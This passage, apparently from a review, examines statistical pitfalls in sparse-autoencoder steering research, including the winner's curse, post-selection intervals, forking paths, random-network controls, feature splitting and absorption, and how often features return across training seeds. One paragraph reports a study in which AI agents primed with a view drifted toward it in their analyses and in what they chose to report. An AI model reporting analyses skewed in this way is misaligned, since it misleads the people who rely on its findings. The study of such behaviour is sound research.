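Noise that all features share does less harm. An analyst who steers with every feature on the same prompts compares them all with the same unsteered replies. If those replies happened to contain unusually many apologies, every feature looks several points better at reducing them, but the ranking stays the same. Shared noise can't make one feature beat another, so although it may shift the winner's figure in any one study, it is as likely to lower that figure as to raise it. Suppose half of the noise variance of 16 is shared and half is specific to each feature. The measured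 effects then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{16 + 8} \approx 4.9$. The winner measures about 16 points on average, and its true effect averages about 10.6, so the average exaggeration falls from 9 points to about 5.

### Three ways to a valid interval

Researchers usually report an effect with a 95% confidence interval, a range designed to contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The standard formula assumes that the analyst chose the feature before seeing the data. In simulations, Neufeld and colleagues computed standard 90% intervals for the winner of a set of candidates. Fewer than 1% of the intervals contained the true value when no candidate had any effect. That share rose to 78% when the effects were of medium strength and 89% when they were strong.

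Post-selection inference is the branch of statistics that repairs such intervals. It offers three main routes, and all of them cost precision.

Data splitting is the easiest method to understand. The analyst uses some of the prompts to choose the feature and its strength, then measures the effect on the remaining, held-out prompts with the ordinary formula. The held-out prompts had no influence on the choice, so the winner's good luck does not carry over to them. This works however the analyst chooses, including by reading labels or following hunches. In the example of 1,000 features, splitting the prompts in half raises the noise in each half from 4 points to 5.7. The winner's true effect is then about 7.5 points rather than 9.2, because the analyst chooses on less data. The estimate is unbiased, but its 95% interval extends 11 points either way, compared with 8 for the full set.

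In a clinical trial this is a serious drawback, because half the patients contribute nothing to the final estimate. Someone who studies a language model can often write or generate more prompts, but the new prompts have to be independent of the old ones. Ten rewordings of the prompts used for selection would carry over much of the same noise.

Another method keeps all the data and widens the intervals. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) constructs an interval for every quantity the analyst might report, making them wide enough that all of them contain their true values with 95% probability. The interval for whichever quantity the analyst picks is therefore valid, whatever the reason for picking it. Berk and colleagues wanted to cover informal decisions too, such as dropping a variable because it seems redundant in hindsight. Their setting is regression, where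 a variable's coefficient depends on which other variables are in the model, so 20 variables can produce more than ten million different coefficients. As the number of variables $p$ increases, the width grows at a rate between $\sqrt{\log p}$ and $\sqrt{p}$, depending on how the variables are related.

A list of steering effects is simpler, with one quantity for each combination of feature and strength, and the Bonferroni correction is enough. For the winner among 1,000 features, it gives an interval from about 2 to 35 points. The uncorrected interval runs from about 10 to 26 and misses the average true value of 9.2. Extending the list widens the intervals surprisingly little. With 16,384 features at three strengths, each interval extends 4.9 standard errors either way, compared with 2 for a single feature. Ten times as many combinations would raise this only to 5.3. But the list must include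 everything the analyst might have reported. If the analyst might switch from counting "sorry" to counting all apologies, the list must include both measures.

Neufeld and colleagues also object that Bonferroni-corrected intervals are least reliable when the analyst has picked the wrong candidate. They simulated studies with one effective candidate among useless ones and applied the Bonferroni correction to 90% intervals. The winner's interval contained the true value in 98% of all the studies, but in only 81% of those where a useless candidate won.

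Conditioning on the selection event avoids that. It means considering how the winner's measurement would vary across only those repetitions of the study in which the same feature wins. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, did this for the lasso, a form of regression that selects variables by setting the coefficients of the others to exactly zero. They showed that all the datasets that lead the lasso to the same variables with the same signs satisfy a set of linear inequalities, $Ay \le b$. Within that region, the estimate follows a normal distribution with its ends cut off at known points, which gives an exact interval.

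For the largest of many independent effects, the inequalities reduce to the condition that the winner beat each of the others. Given the runner-up's value $l$, the winner's measurement follows a normal distribution cut off below $l$. The corrected interval is wider when the winner's lead is smaller. With noise of 4 points, a winner at 18 and a runner-up at 8, the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 26, almost the same as the uncorrected one. If the runner-up is at 17, it runs from about −41 to 24. A narrow win is weak evidence because a poor feature that barely beats 17 would produce the same measurement. In the example of 1,000 features, the winner leads by less than 2 points on average, so very wide intervals would be common. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the average width of such intervals can be infinite.

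Statisticians have found ways to lessen this. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) discusses conditioning only on the selection of the variable being estimated, rather than on the full set of selected variables, which leaves more information for the estimate. Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, add random noise to the scores before picking the highest. The choice then depends less on the exact data, so the interval needs less widening, but the analyst may pick a slightly worse candidate.

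Conditioning has a more basic problem when a person reads labels before choosing, because the calculation requires a rule that gives the selected feature for every dataset that might have occurred. The chatbot's analyst rejected feature 9040 because its label mentioned deliveries and three of the four apologetic replies were about lost parcels. Nobody wrote down a rule for whether to keep the feature if only two replies had been about lost parcels, or if the label had been "problems with orders", so nobody can work out which datasets would have led to feature 5127. If a language model judged labels with a fixed prompt, the rule would at least be repeatable, and the analyst could rerun the whole search on simulated data. However, Neufeld and colleagues warn that such simulations are usually inefficient and sometimes impossible. For searches with a human step, held-out prompts are the practical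 choice.

### Forking paths without fishing

A study that ran only one test can still overstate its evidence, as Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths*. A p-value describes what would happen in other datasets if there were no effect, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with those datasets. If different data would have led to a different test, the single test has the same problem as many tests, even if the researcher wasn't fishing for a result.

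One of their examples is a psychology paper reporting that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. The researchers answered criticism by saying they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that many other results would also have supported the hypothesis, such as a difference for red alone or for pink alone. The paper counted days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. A similar paper in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Either choice looks natural to someone who has seen only one dataset.

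In a later blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018), Gelman adds that decisions about preparing the data count as much as decisions about analysing it. An SAE search has plenty of both. The chatbot's analyst went down one path, but other data could have led to a different choice at every step:

| Step | What the analyst did | What other data might have suggested |
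|---|---|---|
| Example texts | Used eight replies | Replace the parcel replies after noticing them |
| One number per text | Averaged over tokens | Take the highest value, if long replies had diluted the signal |
| Score | Ranked by Cohen's d | Rank by difference of means, if its top features had had better labels |
| Labels | Rejected "late or missing deliveries" | Keep it, if the replies had covered more topics |
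| Strength | Dismissed −16 as gibberish | Prefer −16, if the replies had been readable |
| Outcome | Counted "sorry" | Count every kind of apology, if "sorry" had hardly changed |

Two options at each of six steps make 64 possible analyses, and the choices of layer, dictionary, steering method and rules for excluding prompts multiply that number further. Bonferroni can't correct for analyses that nobody has listed, but testing on held-out prompts can, provided the analyst settles every one of these choices before looking at those prompts. If the analyst changes the outcome measure after a disappointing result, the held-out prompts have become part of the selection.

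In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question, and told each agent which of two opposing views it held. On one question, some were told they believed that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and others that it strengthens it. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none were told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The two groups had nearly identical results after the first round, but the gap between them widened from round to round, and again when the agents chose what to report. The gap persisted when the data were shuffled to remove any real relationship.

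An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports, and the comparisons between groups use only those reports. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Tan and colleagues showed that agents can already search SAE dictionaries, so an analyst who expects a certain kind of feature could run hundreds of defensible searches in an afternoon.

### From the salmon to the language model

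Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that a neural network with random weights is the dead salmon of research on the inner workings of AI models. Such a network has learned nothing, so any explanation of how it performs a task must be an artefact. They passed 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model from Google, and tested whether directions in its activations correlated with positive or negative opinions. Several did at p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these correlations to survive a correction.

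That is the easy case, because it repeats the mistake shown in the original salmon study. In harder cases, the effect is real but has nothing to do with what the network learned. Méloux and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect opinions from the activations of the trained BERT. At every layer, the classifiers did much better than guessing, by margins too large for any correction for multiple comparisons to remove. But when the researchers trained the same classifiers on 100 randomised copies of BERT, no layer of the trained model gave significantly better results than the random copies. A random network still passes on a lot of information about the words it receives, and words such as "awful" are enough to guess an opinion.

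Their remedy is to run the complete method on many randomised systems and see how often it does as well as on the real one. With $B$ randomised runs, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised runs that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

so even 20 runs can produce a p-value just below 0.05. If the method includes a search for the best of thousands, each randomised run includes the same search. The comparison is then between one winner and other winners, and it needs no separate correction for the number of candidates. A steering study can get the same benefit by randomising the directions rather than the network, which is the idea behind a selection-matched control.

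Statistical corrections address only part of the problem Méloux and colleagues see. Their deeper worry is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. More prompts and stricter cut-offs would not help choose between them.

### When the effect is large enough

Defenders of steering can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that the most striking demonstrations change nearly every output, an effect that would survive any correction for the number of features tested. Even for a dictionary of 34 million features, the largest that Templeton and colleagues trained, the Bonferroni cut-off is only about 6 standard errors. If the standard error is 4 points, the cut-off is about 24 points, so a feature that shifts a behaviour by 25 points passes.

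The winner's curse is also weaker when one feature has a much larger true effect than the rest. The estimate that the winner's true effect is half its measured effect assumed that true effects follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that 999 features do nothing and one has a true effect of 30 points. Noise will give the highest-scoring useless feature a measured effect of about 13 points, so the real one will win almost every time, and its measured effect will be right on average. If the real feature's true effect is only 10 points, a useless one will often have a higher measured effect.

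Statisticians on the critical side concede this point. Gelman and Loken write that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and small measurement errors. In simulated experiments with two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that the uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations. For differences of 0.5 or less, they recommend cross-fitting, a form of data splitting in which each part of the data is used in turn to choose a treatment and to measure its effect. They also found that someone who only wants to pick the best treatment should use all the data and skip the correction. So a company that needs a working feature can take the top-ranked one, as long as it doesn't rely on the measured effect size.

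The reply works less well for results of ordinary size. Selection alone can produce the whole difference when one feature appears to beat another by a few points, or SAE steering appears to beat another method by a small margin. An effect also has to be large relative to the noise. The drop in apologies from seven replies to one is 60 percentage points, yet on ten prompts it misses the cut-off for just six tests. Repeating the experiment helps only if the repetitions use new prompts. Generating a hundred replies to each of the same ten prompts would remove the randomness of text generation, but the feature would keep whatever advantage it got from those prompts.

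## Third view: a dictionary is one useful decomposition among many

Some researchers doubt that a dictionary lists things the model contains. They see an SAE as one way of dividing up the model's activations, and think an SAE of another size, which divides them differently, may work just as well. In their view, feature 5127 is a tool for changing the chatbot, and the model has no single apology feature to discover. Defenders and critics of steering results, by contrast, both take the dictionary as given and argue about how well an experiment measures one feature's effect.

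Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a big enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a set canonical, meaning that it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller parts). Varying the dictionary size is a good way to test whether features are canonical, because whoever trains the SAE chooses the size and nothing in the model dictates it. If features were canonical, a larger dictionary would add the missing ones and leave the rest unchanged.

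### A broad feature splits

Instead, a broad feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that a punctuation feature may split into features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no general feature even if the model's behaviour depends on the general category.

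Suppose the chatbot's analyst repeats the search in a dictionary of 65,536 features, where feature 5127 has split into apologies about deliveries and all other apologies. On the same eight replies, the two new features' activations add up to the old ones:

| Feature | Four apologetic replies | Four other replies | Difference of means | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5127, before the split | 3, 3, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 0, 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
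| Apologies about deliveries | 3, 0, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Other apologies | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The second new feature scores zero and is not shortlisted only because three of the four apologetic replies were about lost parcels. If three had been about billing errors, it would have scored higher than the first. The choice of example replies mattered less in the small dictionary, because one feature covered both kinds.

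Whether the split also changes the steered output depends on the new features' directions. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can share a direction and never be active on the same input. If both new features kept the direction of feature 5127 exactly, adding either at −8 would have the same effect as before, and only the labels and ranks would differ.

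The same paper shows how much the answer to its title question depends on what one compares. Let $u$ and $v$ be the activations of two features on the same token, and let a bar mark an average over many tokens. The activation similarity of the two features is

$$\rho = \frac{\overline{uv}}{\sqrt{\overline{u^2}}\,\sqrt{\overline{v^2}}}$$

If a feature splits cleanly, the similarity between its activations and those of each new feature is the square root of the share of its squared activation that the new feature takes over. If it splits into five equal parts, each similarity is √(1/5), or about 0.45. An analyst who requires a similarity of 0.7 would find no match for the old feature by comparing activations, but would find five perfect matches by comparing directions if the new features keep the old one's direction.

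### A specific feature takes over some cases

The labels of split features usually show that they are narrow. Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature remains but fails to activate on some words it should cover, for no apparent reason. Chanin and colleagues found that feature 6510 in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary seems to detect words starting with S, yet it does not activate on "short", which the model can spell. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", supplies the missing information. Its direction is only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as feature 6510's, but on "short" it is about five times as active as 6510 typically is. Deleting feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than deleting any other feature did. The deletion had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component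 from the feature's direction.

Training favors this arrangement. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ the direction for whatever else is particular to "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word's activation is $w_1 + w_2$. An SAE can rebuild it from two features with activation 1 each, for a total of 2. It can also use a single feature with direction $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and activation $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty adds up activations or counts active features.

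Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause of absorption by training an SAE with four latents on four synthetic features. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

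In a steering search, absorption can distort both the ranking and the test. Suppose feature 9040, "late or missing deliveries", has absorbed the apology in replies about parcels. A general apology feature would then be inactive on three of the four apologetic replies and rank low. Feature 9040 would represent the apology in those replies, but the analyst would reject it because of its label. If the analyst steers by clamping the general feature at 0, nothing changes on tokens where it is already inactive, so the apologies for lost parcels remain. Adding the same feature's direction at −8 steers against apologising on every token. Two analysts could also disagree about whether the same feature works because they steer differently.

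*C²R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as defects and adds a training term that discourages an SAE from spreading one concept over several features. Chanin and colleagues are less concerned about splitting, since a single feature for the letter L and separate features for its upper and lower case can each be useful. They worry more about absorption, because a feature that appears to track deceptive behaviour could miss some instances of it.

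### Moving features between dictionaries

In the first systematic study of dictionary size, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They call a feature novel if adding it lowers the reconstruction error, because it brings information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

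Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted features by their cosine similarity to the nearest feature in the smaller dictionary, with a cut-off of 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no match in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest features in the smallest dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3, so a steering search there could not have found it. On text where this feature is active, the smaller SAE's error rose twice as much as the larger one's. Adding all the unmatched features reduced the smallest dictionary's error by almost 10%.

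Randomness in training explains little of this mismatch. In the same study, 94% of features had a match in another dictionary of the same size, while 57% of the features in a 1,536-feature dictionary had a match in one with 768.

Leask and colleagues swapped whole groups of related features to transfer the matched features without counting anything twice. They could move gradually from 768 features to 12,288 by adding the novel features and then swapping the groups, and the error fell on average at both steps. Some groups were ordinary splits, but in others, one feature from the larger dictionary resembled several from the smaller one, which splitting alone doesn't explain.

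Their explanation is that large dictionaries also contain features that combine simpler concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for each object. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, with only one active for each object. Its activations are sparser, but it has no feature for "blue", so an analyst who wants to steer toward blue has to choose among the features for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles.

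To check whether real features are compounds, the researchers trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary instead of on the model's activations. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 learned parts. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked that feature out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they miss much of what distinguishes one feature from another. The parts are not atomic either, since they come from a dictionary whose size the researchers chose.

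The results support the claim that dictionaries of different sizes contain different features, but the exact proportions are less certain. The researchers set the similarity cut-off after exploring the data, at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2. They did not study any dictionaries with millions of features or steer with any of the features.

They advise trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task. In their tests on eight datasets, the size at which a single feature best predicted a label varied from dataset to dataset. The advice is sensible for building a tool, but in a steering study it adds another search. A result reported from the best of four sizes needs the same correction as one from the best of four steering strengths.

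### Concepts that are not single directions

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts are curved shapes, which they call manifolds, rather than the directions or families of directions described so far. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differ mainly in one respect, such as a colour, a temperature or a day of the week, and plotted the activations. The activations for the days of the week formed a ring. When they moved the activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

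A ring lies in a plane, and many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. SAE activations can't be negative, so reaching every point on a ring around the origin takes at least three directions, for example three spaced 120 degrees apart. The same three directions rotated by 20 degrees reconstruct the ring just as accurately. If the points are evenly spread, the average sparsity penalty is also the same, so training doesn't favor either set. An SAE with more features available might use seven, one for each day of the week. All three solutions are valid, and a search for "the Thursday feature" gives a different answer in each.

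Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two clean ways for an SAE to represent such a shape. A small fixed group of features can span all of it, or each feature can cover one patch. They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two, with many partly redundant features for each shape. For calendar years, some features tracked the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

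This geometry would also explain why steering with one feature can be brittle. If the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, adding the Thursday direction at strength 1 to a Wednesday activation gives a result that points halfway between the two days, at 1.8 times the normal distance from the centre. At strength 5, the result points most of the way to Thursday but is 5.7 times as far out as normal, a distance that ordinary text never produces. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains earlier disappointing results, and their own steering experiments moved between averages rather than along single features. It is unknown whether apologising or refusing has a curved shape of this kind.

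### One refusal feature or five

Refusal, one of the behaviours that steering studies most often try to change, shows the consequences most clearly. Suppose a small dictionary has one refusal feature and a larger one has five, for requests about weapons, drugs, fraud, hacking and self-harm. Each of the five has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the old feature's direction, and the rest of its direction represents its topic. If the old feature worked at strength 5, a new one needs a strength of about 7 to push the model equally far toward refusal, and it also pushes the model by about 5 toward its topic. The weapons feature will probably score best if many of the test prompts are about weapons, and the drugs feature if many are about drugs. A search that reports only the best feature could therefore return a general refusal feature from the small dictionary and a feature for refusing weapons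 requests from the larger one, even though the model is the same.

Even a small real dictionary may have no single refusal feature. Khan and colleagues shortlisted 100 candidates in each of two public dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Steering raised the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points for 88 of them in the dictionary of about 16,000 features and for 89 in the one of about 65,000. In the smaller dictionary, 23 features tied for the lowest sufficient strength. Testing more finely spaced strengths would break some of these ties, and without a comparison to random directions it is unclear how many of the 88 relate specifically to refusal. Even so, the steering results do not determine which one a paper should present as the model's refusal feature. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly looks both for features that different categories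 of refusal share and for features specific to one category. Liu and colleagues found that combining similar features steers better than using only the top-ranked ones, as one would expect if a dictionary spreads one function over several features.

Findings about whole populations of features can hold across dictionary sizes more consistently than the choice of the best feature does. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) measured how changes of script, wording, language and meaning affect the set of active features in Gemma-3-27B, and the pattern was nearly identical with dictionaries of 16,000 and 262,000 features. When Duan replaced a Llama dictionary of 32,000 features with one of 128,000, the side effects of steering remained predictable, but using the predictions to select features helped less reliably.

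Population figures can also change with dictionary size, however. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) measured what share of the features that fine-tuning disrupted were "collateral", its term for a broad kind of feature. In one late layer, the share fell from 42.5% with 16,000 features to 12% with 262,000. In an early layer on another task, it rose from 30% to 50%. The paper's main qualitative conclusions held at the largest size.

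Given results like these, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

### The case for expecting consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) think it is too early to give up on finding consistent features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, they argue that well-designed SAEs can learn largely the same features in every training run, and that researchers should report this consistency alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. They point out that if features depend on the run, papers that steer with them or delete them may be describing accidents of training.

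Their theoretical argument assumes a dictionary in which no two different combinations of at most $k$ features produce the same activation. Hillar and Sommer proved that, given sufficiently varied data, any two such dictionaries that rebuild the data perfectly from $k$ features at a time must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features. The ring of weekdays breaks this condition because its three directions lie in one plane, and any two of them can produce every point in that plane if negative values are allowed. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same problem in synthetic data, where features confined to a shared plane were not reliably recovered individually.

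Real SAEs also leave part of every activation unexplained, and nobody can check whether the data are as varied as the theorem requires. Song and colleagues accept this and treat consistency on real language models as an empirical finding that the theorem does not guarantee.

Song and colleagues disagree with Leask and colleagues less than they seem to, because they keep the dictionary size fixed and vary only the randomness in training. Repeated runs could always produce the same dictionary at 16,384 features and the same one at 65,536, even if the two dictionaries divided apologies differently. Size also affects consistency. In Song and colleagues' synthetic data, an SAE with more features than there were true ones recovered the true features well, but different runs settled on different near-duplicates. An SAE with too few features missed some of the true ones. Because common concepts get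 a disproportionate share of the features, one dictionary can have near-duplicates for common concepts and gaps for rare ones.

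## Does the chosen feature return when the autoencoder is retrained?

Unlike the dictionary size, which an analyst chooses, the random seed is left to chance. If the chatbot's analyst retrained the SAE on the same text with the same settings but a different seed, the chatbot itself would stay the same. A feature that disappeared after retraining would therefore be at least partly a product of the original training run.

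### What counts as the same feature

Most researchers who compare training runs use the same cut-off as Gerasimov and colleagues, a cosine similarity of 0.7. Chance practically never produces a match that close. In GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, and the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature would reach only about 0.14. For steering, though, 0.7 is a loose standard, because it allows an angle of 46 degrees. If the closest feature to 5127 in the new dictionary has a similarity of exactly 0.7, adding it at strength −8 moves the activation by 5.6 in the intended direction and by 5.7 at right angles to it.

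Researchers also have to decide whether two old features can match the same new one. Nearest matching allows this because it pairs each old feature with the most similar new one. One-to-one assignment gives every old feature a different partner and chooses the pairs that maximize total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. Suppose new feature 12806 has a similarity of 0.93 with old feature 5127 and 0.75 with old feature 3301, and neither old feature has a similarity above 0.3 with any other new feature. Under nearest matching, both old features count as having returned. Under one-to-one assignment, 5127 is paired with 12806, and 3301 gets a partner with a similarity of at most 0.3, so only 5127 counts as having returned. Such cases are rare in practice. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules on the same SAEs, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

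The measured match rate can depend heavily on which vectors are compared. Besides its decoder direction, every feature has a row of encoder weights, which determines the inputs it responds to. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* compares both across SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of features had a decoder match with similarity above 0.7 in another run. Only 1.7% passed a stricter test, which required the encoder and decoder to match the same feature in the other run, both with similarity above 0.7.

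### Two studies, 30% and 75%

Paulo and Belrose (2025) use that stricter test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained their SAEs on the same text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For a dictionary of 131,072 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features had a counterpart in a second run. For 32,768 features on a feedforward layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% did. Training more SAEs revealed more counterparts, but slowly. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

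Some of the features without counterparts were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. The feature it was matched with in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

Gerasimov and colleagues wanted a figure for each feature rather than for a pair of dictionaries. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, and a billion tokens of training text. They took one SAE as the starting point and counted how many of the $N = 95$ others contained a nearest match for each of its features:

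$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the first SAE and $d_j^{(k)}$ is a direction in SAE $k$. The result estimates the feature's seed stability, which averaged about 0.75 over all features. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. They found that 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the remaining 38% fell in between. A separate comparison in the same paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size, so the shares are uncertain by several percentage points.

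They repeated the measurement for other types of SAE on the same layer:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
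| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of on each token, and HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several levels of sparsity. ReLU is the most stable type and reconstructs worst, but greater stability doesn't always mean worse reconstruction. JumpReLU with 93 active features explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable features.

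With more training, the unstable share fell early, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, while the stable share was still rising slowly. Among TopK SAEs on other models and layers, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B to 47% for an SAE with 65,536 features at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

### Why the headline figures differ

Paulo and Belrose's 30% should be compared with the mean of 0.75, because both describe the share of features expected to return in a single retrained SAE. The 52% is the share of features that return almost every time, which is a much stricter criterion.

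Part of the gap arises because Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions when matching features. This effect may be small, because encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated in Paulo and Belrose's data, unlike in the SAEs trained on digits. Dictionary size probably matters more. The Llama dictionary had eight times as many features as the GPT-2 one, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

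The training recipe can also change the result a lot. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. Length of training can't explain why Paulo and Belrose's figures are lower than those of Gerasimov and colleagues, because Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on 8 billion tokens and Gerasimov and colleagues trained theirs on one billion. Neither team tested the differences between the two setups one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes, and neither team's figures can be assumed to hold for a different model and recipe.

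Song and colleagues report a third kind of figure. They assign partners one to one and average the similarities of all the pairs, whether or not they are close:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\cos\left(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

In this formula $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the directions in two dictionaries of $m$ features, and $\pi$ assigns each feature a partner. TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. These scores are average similarities, not the share of features that return. An average of 0.79 could come from three quarters of the pairs having a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.3, in which case a quarter of the features would have no counterpart.

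Song and colleagues contradict the other two studies on the choice of SAE type. Their ReLU SAEs scored only 0.47 and 0.57, well below TopK. They reported the most consistent of six sparsity settings for each type, which favours every type a little and can't produce a gap that wide. More likely, the ReLU scores were low because those dictionaries contained many features that were almost never active. Such features rarely have a close partner, and they count as much as any other in the average. In the TopK dictionaries on Pythia, the rarest features had a mean similarity of 0.51 with their partners, and the most frequent ones 0.96. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, mention inactive features as a possible explanation for the conflict but leave the question open.

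### What the unstable features are like

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the model depends on stable and unstable features by deleting features of each kind from the reconstruction, replacing the real activation with the result, and measuring how much worse the model predicted the next token. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the stable features still worsened the predictions and reduced the variance explained far more than deleting the unstable ones.

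An unstable feature may still steer well. The deletion experiment suggests that the model relies little on unstable features in normal use, but it did not test them as steering directions. Unlike deletion, steering by addition also acts on tokens where the feature is inactive, often at a strength that never occurs naturally.

The automatic labels of stable and unstable features also differ. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. Labels such as 'words starting with "Div"' were typical of unstable features, and labels such as "reflexive pronouns" were typical of stable ones. GPT-5 sorted 88 of 100 features into the right group using only the explanations. "Expressions of apology" sounds more like the label of a stable feature, which gives the chatbot's analyst a weak reason to expect the feature to return after retraining.

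Unstable features lie in much the same region from run to run, so they aren't simply noise. As a group they occupied fewer dimensions than stable features, with an effective rank of 59–65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80%. (Effective rank counts dimensions but gives less weight to those that the directions barely use.) The main dimensions of the unstable features in one run also described the unstable features of other runs well. The features' individual directions within that region differ between runs, as with the ring of weekdays.

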